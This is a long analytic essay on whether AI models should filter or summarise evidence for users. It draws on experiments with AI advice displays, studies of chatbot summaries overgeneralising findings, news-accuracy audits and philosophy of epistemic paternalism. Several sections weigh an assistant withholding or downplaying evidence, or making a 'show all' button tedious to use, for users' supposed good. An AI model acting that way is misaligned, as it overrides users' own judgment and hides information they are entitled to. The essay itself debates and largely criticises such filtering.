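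In the August 2026 version of their fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, and gave it web access. It classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements correctly. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, the predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as other people responded to GPT-4o's in 2024, and no one has repeated the experiment with human participants. The test may also understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the economists checked were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

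### When a yes or no beats a probability

Coarsening an AI score improved decisions in an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked them to approve applications for loans they expected to be repaid on time and reject the others, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the application. Another also saw the AI score as a probability. Three more groups learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

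The 50% threshold worked best, as the economists had predicted. Specialists who saw this coarser signal were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full probability, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. The signal closed 40% of the gap between the decisions people made with the full probability and the decisions they would have made by updating correctly.

Suppose an application scores 55%, and the specialist has a slightly bad feeling about it. She might reject it, although the score favours approval and already accounts for any information in her feeling. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell this application from one that scores 90%, which she would correctly approve, so she approves both. The simpler display can also help someone who overreacts to small differences in the score, so the designer doesn't need to know exactly how she errs.

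Specialists who saw the 50% signal decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability, so closer attention cannot easily explain the improvement. They are more like the noisy user who chose better with the short summary than the student who read harder when the lesson contained less. With real money at stake, more than half of the participants also preferred either a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full probability. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus for it. A receiver in the attention models would never ask for less information, so either ignoring a number takes effort or these specialists suspected that they would misuse it.

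Filtering therefore helped the specialists decide better and faster, and many of them asked for it. But the loan task favoured coarsening, since by design the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when people have no such knowledge, an AI deciding alone would do better than any display. Participants in their own study could look things up, and a display that only tells such people what to answer can lead them to ignore what they find. Even in the fact-checking data, a yes-or-no signal would be best if the only aim were to get people to follow the AI.

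The loan experiment also shows that a designer has to know a lot about individual users. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI assistance as women did, although the two groups performed about equally without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that using each specialist's past decisions to set a personal threshold would give about 45% of them a different threshold from the common one and raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. A lender can do this because it eventually learns which loans were repaid, but an assistant that answers a one-off question seldom finds out whether its user decided well.

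### Choosing when to show anything

A designer can also show the AI's full output for some cases and nothing for others, as the system in *Should I stay or should I show?* does. It chose the cases using records of how often people were right about each kind of case with and without help. When people had to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, always showing them a model's prediction lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it for at most 30% of the emails, chosen by the system, raised accuracy to about 81%. When people labeled noisy photographs, always showing suggested labels raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and selection added only about one more percentage point.

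A simpler rule, which showed help whenever a classifier had low confidence in its answer, never did better on the emails than showing nothing. It failed because it measured how hard a case was, and help can make people's decisions on hard cases worse. An assistant therefore can't use difficulty alone to identify which questions its user would answer better with more evidence. To learn that, the researchers needed decisions from at least two people on every case in their data, one made with help and one without, and no such record exists for a new question about a user's own life.

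In the two user studies, 545 people each classified 20 emails or photographs, with help available for at most 6 or 14 of them.

| Task | System chose | Participant chose | Followed help chosen by the system | Followed help they had requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% correct | 77% correct | 91% | 93% |
| Emails | 82% correct | 83% correct | 85% | 96% |

The small difference on the emails may be due to chance. If everyone had followed the system's help whenever it appeared, they would have classified 85% of the emails correctly. The lower figure for unrequested help doesn't prove that volunteering advice makes people resist it, because people who ask for help have usually decided that they need it, and the study was not designed to settle that question.

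How people interpret an assistant's silence also matters. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system for clinicians that withheld predictions likely to mislead them. This undid part of the harm caused by inaccurate predictions. But when clinicians were told that the system had abstained on a case, they made significantly more false negative errors, possibly because they took the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A receiver in the models would know exactly how often a problem is present when the system is silent, and would correct for it.

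Adding explanation has its own risks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment with 752 people who held relevant information that the AI lacked. When they saw its reasoning, they trusted its recommendation more and relied less on their own knowledge. Brief and long reasoning both had this effect, so the amount of reading was probably not the cause. Leaving the reasoning out might have kept people using their own knowledge, but it would also have given them less to check the recommendation against.

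### What summaries drop and distort

The designers of all these experiments knew what they were leaving out, but a language model writing a summary may drop a qualification that nobody meant to remove. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, analysed 4,900 summaries to see whether chatbots stated scientific findings more broadly than the original papers did. Some chatbots were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as human summarisers, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. The worst included versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, and newer versions overgeneralised more than older ones. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation about twice as likely as asking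 for a simple summary.

An overgeneralised claim does more damage than an ordinary garbling. Suppose a trial finds that a drug helps people over 60, and that in 40% of such cases the drug helps people of all ages, while in the other 60% it helps only those over 60. A 45-year-old who reads "it helped people over 60" gives the drug a 40% chance of helping her. If she instead reads "it helps" and takes that literally, she thinks it will certainly help her. If she knew that the chatbot always dropped the age group, she would still arrive at 40%, as receivers in the models do, but real readers of summaries seldom know this.

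*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't say how many people they apply to. Scientists and language models often write this way. The study found that the three groups' interpretations did not match, so an assistant could repeat a scientist's own words and still leave a lay reader with a different belief from the scientist's.

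Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Someone deciding whether to read a paper may need only its general direction, which a shorter sentence can give, but the 45-year-old needs the age group. A filter therefore can't identify which qualifications matter without information about the reader's decision, and a user who types "summarise this paper" hasn't provided it.

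The broadest check so far covered answers about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that the European Broadcasting Union coordinated with the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kind, found in 31%, concerned sources, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

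These figures count flaws in what the assistants wrote. They don't measure how often an assistant left out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind, which is what the official's clerk was judged on. Sourcing errors still matter for a filter, because a reader who wants to check the evidence behind a short answer has to start from its sources. A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC also lists as faults an overconfident tone and answers that change too much with the wording of the question. If what the assistant includes depends on the wording, the user can hardly learn its policy from experience.

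The share of answers with significant problems fell within the year, from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later round, according to the security association ASIS International. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models got worse over a similar period, so progress on one kind of error is weak evidence of progress on another. Neither study covers any model released after July 2025.

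### Learning from a finished answer

People may learn less from a summary, even an accurate one, than from searching for themselves. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, using either ChatGPT or a Google search, and then wrote advice for a friend. The abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), attributes the difference they found to the format. A synthesised answer spares the user the work of finding and combining sources, which is part of how people learn.

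Gizmodo's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* reports that ChatGPT users felt they had learned less than web search users and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and contained fewer facts. They could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. In a separate experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that they found the advice based on ChatGPT-style searches less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

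Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries even in some experiments where the researchers gave both groups identical facts, so missing facts did not explain the difference in those experiments. The attention models cannot explain this result when the only difference is who combines the facts. In those models, a sender who combines the facts saves the receiver effort but leaves her belief, and therefore her decision, unchanged.

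Melumad and Yun measured what people could pass on to others, not how well they decide. The tenant with ten charges needs only the total, so an assistant that adds them up does her no harm even if she learns nothing about leases. But someone who wants to grow vegetables will face dozens of small decisions that the summary doesn't cover. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that the participants were paid regardless of how good their advice was. People with more at stake might have asked the chatbot more questions.

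Other research has found mixed results. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier comparison in which people who did research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but engaged less deeply with the material. It also cites an experiment in which undergraduates using ChatGPT felt more engaged but did worse on tests than a group using traditional methods. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate the use of language models in education with moderate to large gains in achievement, although it calls the evidence provisional. Those analyses cover many ways of studying with a chatbot, so they don't contradict the finding that a ready-made summary teaches less than a search.

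Outside the laboratory, an assistant may also change where people look next. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examined people's browsing and found that language model use was associated with more exploration by individual users and a shift in which parts of the web got their attention. Curious people may be more likely to use language models, so this association does not show that the models caused the exploration. It does suggest that people often consult other sources after reading a synthesised answer. The laboratory comparisons could miss this if their participants stopped at the first adequate reply.

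## Whether these results justify assistants that select evidence

An assistant with fifty documents has to leave something out when its user has ten minutes. The argument for letting it choose what to leave out, with her decision in mind, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The user cannot process everything that bears on her question.
2. Some selections of the evidence lead her to better decisions than full disclosure would.
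3. The assistant can find such a selection.
4. Better decisions are what the assistant should serve.
5. So the assistant should show her that selection instead of everything.

### What overload justifies

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it supports less than it seems to. In Bloedel and Segal's model, a receiver with limited attention still does best when everything is available, because she picks out the parts she wants. An assistant strengthens this objection, since it can read all fifty documents and answer her questions about them. But she can ask only about things she has some reason to suspect are there, so, like the official with twenty identical envelopes, she needs help finding the evidence that matters.

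That help does not require withholding anything. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* (2025), a philosophy paper, says that someone who summarises a study to spare readers the detail does not interfere with their inquiry unless the summary is unrepresentative and the rest of the evidence is hard to reach. Hardly anyone would object to an assistant that gives a short, representative answer with its sources. An assistant that leaves out a relevant finding because seeing it would lead the user to a worse decision is controversial, and only the case for this kind of assistant needs the other premises.

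Premise 2 is true as worded because it is limited to "some". Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such selections exist, and the loan specialists made better decisions with less information. But the fact-checkers made worse decisions when they could not see the AI's probability, so the premise does not justify withholding information in general.

The analysis also considers only one decision at a time, but the same evidence may matter to other decisions. The spillovers paper gives the example of a murder case. Mustard knows that Wadsworth is the killer and wants Peacock to believe it. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett was seen leaving the house, because he thinks Peacock would give it too much weight. But Peacock knows things about Scarlett's job and debts that Mustard doesn't. If he had told her about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was Wadsworth's partner in an insurance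 fraud.

A small chance of such a spillover can cancel the benefit. Suppose leaving out a detail improves one decision by 3 points on average. If the detail had a one-in-ten chance of improving another decision by 30 points, the user gains nothing overall. Leaving out a detail could also improve the other decision by preventing a second mistake. But the paper argues that people usually read evidence correctly, so removing some of it will do harm more often than good.

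### Whether the assistant can find the selection

A sender has to know how much effort reading takes. The teacher who slightly underestimated it did more harm than he would have by disclosing everything. The spillovers paper adds that whoever withholds evidence must understand every field in which it might matter and know what else the other person knows. Human experts seldom meet the first of these two requirements, because their expertise is narrow. A general-purpose assistant comes closer, but its breadth doesn't help it learn what Peacock knows about Scarlett. If it remembers earlier conversations, it may know more about Peacock than a scientist addressing the public would, but only what she has mentioned.

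An assistant needs more than knowledge to qualify for selecting a user's evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority must be able and prepared to help a person reach her own goals as an inquirer. Croce proposes that the right to interfere depends on the interferer's intellectual virtues, and extends this account to groups and institutions. On either view, a user would have to consider the aims of the company behind the assistant as well as the assistant's knowledge.

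Defenders of these assistants can reply that the user makes mistakes too. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that people are biased and also overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should accept help but not why they themselves should. The fact-checkers were overconfident in this way. A fair test therefore compares the assistant's selection with the one the user would make herself.

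How good the assistant has to be depends on whether the receiver can notice its mistakes. Suppose she decides correctly 70% of the time when she sees all the evidence, 80% with a good selection and 50% with one that omits something vital. The assistant then helps her only if it selects well more than two-thirds of the time. If she can notice that something is missing and look for it, raising the 50% to 60%, the assistant needs to select well only more than half the time. Many users won't look for what is missing. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

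### Whose measure counts

Premise 4 is less harmless than it sounds, because in the attention models the user's better decisions require effort that she would rather avoid. Whether the assistant may impose this effort on her depends on who gains and on what she has asked for.

Filtering evidence often benefits people other than the receiver. When the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror's net payoff falls by 10, and wrong verdicts become 20 percentage points rarer. If a wrong verdict causes everyone else a total loss of more than 50, half the juror's own loss of 100, exclusion does more good than harm, because 20% of 50 is 10. Lester and colleagues say that their judge is not acting paternalistically, because he gets the jury to work harder for the sake of others, for whom so much depends on the verdict. Dworkin's *Paternalism* makes the same distinction using John Stuart Mill's principle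 of liberty, which holds that preventing harm to others can justify compelling someone, but the person's own good cannot.

A hospital could use this argument to justify an assistant that shortens patients' files so that doctors read them more carefully. But the hospital could just tell its doctors to read the files. If it filters them instead, it becomes partly responsible for the doctors' mistakes. Coeckelbergh (2025) doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs shaped by influences beyond their control, and the spillovers paper holds that whoever withholds evidence is partly responsible for the resulting harm.

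Some users ask for help with their attention. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) predicts that people will give AI agents goals such as "I want to be smarter". The receiver in the attention models would never ask for such help. But a real student may want on Sunday to study hard on Tuesday, and know that she won't feel like it then. Suppose her κ on Tuesday will be 0.75, and that on Sunday she gives the effort half the weight she will give it on Tuesday. By the thresholds worked out earlier, on Sunday she should ask the teacher to merge the uncertain statements with the false ones. On Tuesday she would prefer the full lesson, so the arrangement works only if she can't cancel it immediately.

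*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that if a system funnels someone towards a decision, her agreement is not really her own, even if she is well informed. An assistant could obtain the student's consent to filtering in this way by choosing what she reads about its filter. She avoids the problem if she agrees before the filtering starts and knows what she is agreeing to.

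If a user hasn't asked the assistant to select evidence for her and nobody else is affected, the assistant is overriding her own view of what is worth her effort. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) allows that paternalism can count as assistance when it leads a person to choose according to her own goals and values, but says such cases are likely to be fairly rare. A user who picks the wrong flag through carelessness may be one, since she gains nothing from her mistakes, but a student who skims because she has better things to do is not.

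### Interfering for the sake of someone's beliefs

Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, to improve her beliefs. Alvin Goldman started the debate in 1991 with the example of a judge who withholds evidence from jurors so that they are more likely to reach the truth. He was testing the principle that anyone who controls the evidence should share all of it that can be obtained with negligible effort or expense. This principle resembles the free-information theorem applied to two people. His other cases, as Jackson recounts in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, include school curricula that leave out creationism and rules against deceptive advertising.

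Jackson points out that most of these interferences also have other motives. A judge, for example, wants true verdicts mainly so that the innocent go free. Similarly, the senders in the attention models value accurate beliefs only for their effect on decisions.

Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* bases a dilemma on this difference. If better beliefs matter because they make a person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it must sometimes approve of making her beliefs worse. A doctor may help a patient by giving her a sugar pill she believes is medicine, and a government may keep people off drugs by exaggerating the dangers. If better beliefs matter in themselves, it is hard to see why they should outweigh a person's right to run her own life. Bullock imagines a person with no interest in physics who learns some from lectures someone plays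 while she sleeps, and who still has a right to complain.

Filtering does not always force a choice between better decisions and better beliefs. Under squared-distance costs, the two improve together. The further the student's belief moves from the prior on average, the closer it ends up to the truth:

average squared error of her belief = constant − average squared distance moved.

The receiver's attention cost is κ times the distance moved. No policy can give her a higher net payoff than full disclosure, so if withholding improves her decisions, it must also raise her attention cost. Her beliefs must therefore become more accurate too. In the κ = 0.75 example, downplaying reduces the average squared error of her beliefs from 0.444 to 0.184.

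The summary that helps the noisy user choose better also tells her less. Improving her beliefs therefore could not justify an assistant that hid the stakes. The justification would have to be her welfare, and it would then face the first half of Bullock's dilemma.

Ahlstrom-Vij's "alignment condition" allows interference only if it improves the person's beliefs and any other reasons either support it or are neutral. Downplaying fails this test when only the student is affected, because by her own measure the extra effort outweighs the better exam result. Sorting the official's dispatches passes, because she reads just as many and decides better. Bullock thinks no interference with a competent adult for her own sake could pass, because her claim to decide for herself always counts against it. Bullock would instead weigh the competing reasons case by case. The philosopher Michael Bishop, quoted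 on the publisher's page for Ahlstrom-Vij's book, had worries about the argument but thought it succeeded with slight modifications.

A different objection concerns respect. *Paternalism at a Distance* reports the philosopher Jonathan Quong's view that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as unable to pursue her own interests, which denies her status as a free and equal citizen. This objection applies directly to Ahlstrom-Vij's case for interference, which starts from the claim that people judge their own abilities poorly. It applies less clearly to the teacher, who thinks the student is perfectly rational but doesn't count the student's effort, though the student might find that no more respectful.

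Defenders of these assistants can question whether anyone decides alone. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) discusses recent philosophical work that holds that autonomous decisions depend on support from other people and sources, and it considers language models as part of that support when patients give informed consent. On this view, a well-chosen page can leave a patient more autonomous than the whole file would. But an assistant can offer that page as support and still let the patient see the whole file.

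### Deleting, merging, ranking and layering

An assistant can reduce what a user has to read in several ways, and they differ in what she can get back.

| Method | What happens to the rest | If she can skip freely but reading takes effort | If she must open items to judge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | It is gone, and she may not know it existed | Can change how she reads | Helps if the cut-off suits her time |
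| Merging | It survives only in a total or a general statement | Can change how she reads | Helps if she needs only the total |
| Ranking | It is further down | Changes nothing | Helps if she starts at the top |
| Layering | It is behind a short answer | Changes something only if opening it takes effort | Helps in the same way as ranking |
| Showing on request | She gets it if she asks | Changes something only if asking takes effort | Helps if she can guess what is missing |

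Merging does no harm when only the sum of the parts matters, as with the tenant's ten charges, but it can do a lot of harm when the parts conflict. If a drug extends life by four weeks for half of patients and shortens it by four weeks for the rest, its average effect is zero. A user who reads "no effect" doesn't learn that the drug helps some patients and harms others, which is what she needed to know.

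Ranking evidence is milder than deleting it, but Jackson still counts it as possible interference, because the order in which people read evidence affects their conclusions. This effect can also help them, and Jackson cites Bansback and colleagues, who argue that patients choose treatments better when the most important information comes first.

Presenting evidence in layers is transparent only to the extent that the lower layers are accessible. The spillovers paper leaves open whether a report withholds an awkward finding by putting it in footnote 38. The same question arises when an assistant mentions a contrary study only after three clicks.

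Showing evidence only on request suits people who would rather not know something. Bullock describes Daphne, who has had a genetic test and then, while pregnant, decides she does not want the result. The test found no problem, so she is worrying for nothing, and Bullock thinks the doctor should probably tell her anyway. But telling her is also paternalistic, because it interferes with her inquiry against her wishes, so showing everything to everyone is not a neutral policy either.

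### A button that shows everything

If the assistant adds a button that reveals all the evidence and takes no effort to press, the user regains every option that the sender in Lipnowski and colleagues' model took away. A rational user then ends up where she would have been under full disclosure. How this affects her decisions depends on why the selection helped.

| Why the selection helped | Does she press the button? | What happens |
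|---|---|---|
| It kept the student from skimming | Yes, her net payoff rises from −0.476 to −0.389 | Her exam loss returns from 0.114 to 0.222 |
| It kept the juror from relying on the easy evidence | Yes, her net payoff rises from −45 to −35 | Wrong verdicts return from 10% to 30% |
| It spared the official worthless dispatches | Only if she has time left | She keeps the gain |
| It hid the stakes from a noisy user | No, if she understands her own mistakes | She keeps the gain |

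For the official, the button can even add to the gain, provided the extra dispatches go underneath the clerk's pile and not into it. Suppose she has time for twelve, and the clerk's eight include the critical one 75% of the time. She reads all eight and then four of the other twelve, so she finds it with probability

0.75 + 0.25 × 4/12 = 83%.

She would find it 75% of the time without the button and 60% of the time in an unsorted pile.

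The button therefore shows whether a filter saves a user's effort or extracts more of it. If the gain remains when the button is free and she understands it, she is better off by her own standards, and the assistant doesn't need a paternalistic defence. If the gain disappears, it depended on effort she would not have chosen to make.

A designer could keep the second kind of filter working by making the button tedious to use. Pressing it raises the student's net payoff by 0.087, so she won't press it if doing so takes more effort than that. If the teacher merges the uncertain statements with the false ones instead of downplaying, pressing raises the student's net payoff by only 0.028, so less effort is enough to deter her. In each case, the effort needed to deter her equals the amount by which the filter leaves her worse off, so making the button tedious is another form of the same paternalism.

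The button does less damage if the student finds it late. Suppose she reads the downplayed lesson in full and only then discovers that she can look behind the label "uncertain". She has already learned which statements are certain, and according to the formulas she would then sort the rest roughly into those that lean true and those that lean false. Her exam loss would fall further, from 0.114 to 0.085. But this works only if she doesn't know about the button beforehand, because once she does, she will go straight to the full version and skim.

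Real users may not press the button when the models predict they will. Overconfident users, the people Ahlstrom-Vij worries about, may open the full evidence and make worse choices. Others may leave the button alone out of habit, much as a third of the Swedish savers stayed in the default fund, so a low rate of use doesn't show that people approve of the filter. The full evidence should at least come in a useful order, since the firms in Persson's model mislead customers by giving them everything at once.

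Users can already ask a conversational assistant what it left out, whereas the teacher's printed lesson can't answer questions. If an assistant downplayed some findings and a user asked which ones, it would have to tell her, refuse to answer, or lie. If it answers honestly, the policy of downplaying findings works only as long as asking seems like too much trouble.

### Disclosing the rule, setting it and checking it

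In the attention models, the user already knows how the filter works, so telling her does not remove the gain. The teacher could print at the top of the lesson that about one in four of the answers marked "uncertain" is really true or false. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a list of values for AI models, under which undisclosed nudging towards conclusions violates people's epistemic autonomy. Disclosure would satisfy that part of the list, but epistemic paternalism is listed as a separate violation, so the teacher's lesson would still not meet the list's standards.

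A language model's selection of evidence is harder to describe than the teacher's. It can change with the wording of the question, so there may be no short rule that describes it. Each answer could instead come with a note on the selection, for example that the model read fifty documents, used eight and left out three that disagreed with the answer. The user can read this in a few seconds and decide whether to look further.

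She could also set the filter herself. This works well for the official, who knows how many dispatches she has time to read, while the clerk can only guess. In the attention models, a user would switch the filter off, just as she would press the button, unless she were the student planning on Sunday. A user who sets her own filter can hide evidence she dislikes, and an assistant that goes along with this respects her choice but makes her beliefs less accurate.

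Outside auditors can detect bias that no single user could. A customer of the biased retailer would need to see about 14,000 mildly bad products under each policy to detect the bias, which at one a month would take more than a thousand years per policy. An auditor with the records of 28,000 customers, half under each policy, would need a month of data. But the auditor would have to look at which mistakes customers made, because their average payoff would look fine.

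An operator could make such checks easier by showing all the evidence to a small random group of users, comparing their decisions and reading time with those of other users, and asking which version they prefer. Users who decide better, read for longer and want the full version back would be in the student's position.

### One filter for millions

The models so far have one sender and usually one receiver, but a popular assistant selects evidence for millions of people, who can all miss the same evidence as a result. Suppose ten doctors on a committee each rely on an assistant that misses a critical study one time in four, and any doctor who sees the study tells the others. If the assistants' omissions are independent, the committee misses the study about once in a million cases. If all ten doctors use the same assistant and get the same selection, the committee misses it one time in four.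 Each doctor's assistant is equally reliable in both cases, but doctors who get the same selection can't tell one another about a study it left out.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes a shift from search engines, which listed competing sources and left users to compare them, to conversational assistants, which combine the sources into one authoritative answer. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging by large AI systems could invisibly shape what a whole society thinks and weaken the scattered trial and error by which people find the truth. Ahlstrom-Vij, though a defender of epistemic paternalism, says in a passage Bullock quotes that there might be very strong reasons against letting a government remove all misleading information from public life, even if people's beliefs improved.

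Governments could also demand filtering. The Blog of the APA (2026) notes that freedom of expression is often taken to include a right to seek and receive information, as in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and that some regulations on what chatbots may say could violate it. A law that required assistants to withhold evidence for users' own good would raise this problem, even if it left users free to ask anything.

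Sharing one filter among many people also has advantages, because it is easier to audit than a million people's private reading habits and a single correction reaches everyone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that agents could protect people from manipulation and help them in dealings where the other side knows much more. A tenant whose landlord lists ten separate charges would benefit, as would every other tenant with the same assistant.

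Competing assistants would restore some independence, but only if they miss different things. An operator could also build variety into a single assistant. Suppose it reads 50 documents, uses eight, and adds to each answer one of the other 42, chosen at random. If a million people ask the same question, about 24,000 of them will see each omitted document. Each user has one more document to look at, and if an omitted document matters, somebody will notice. The others will benefit only if that person can report it and the operator acts on the report.
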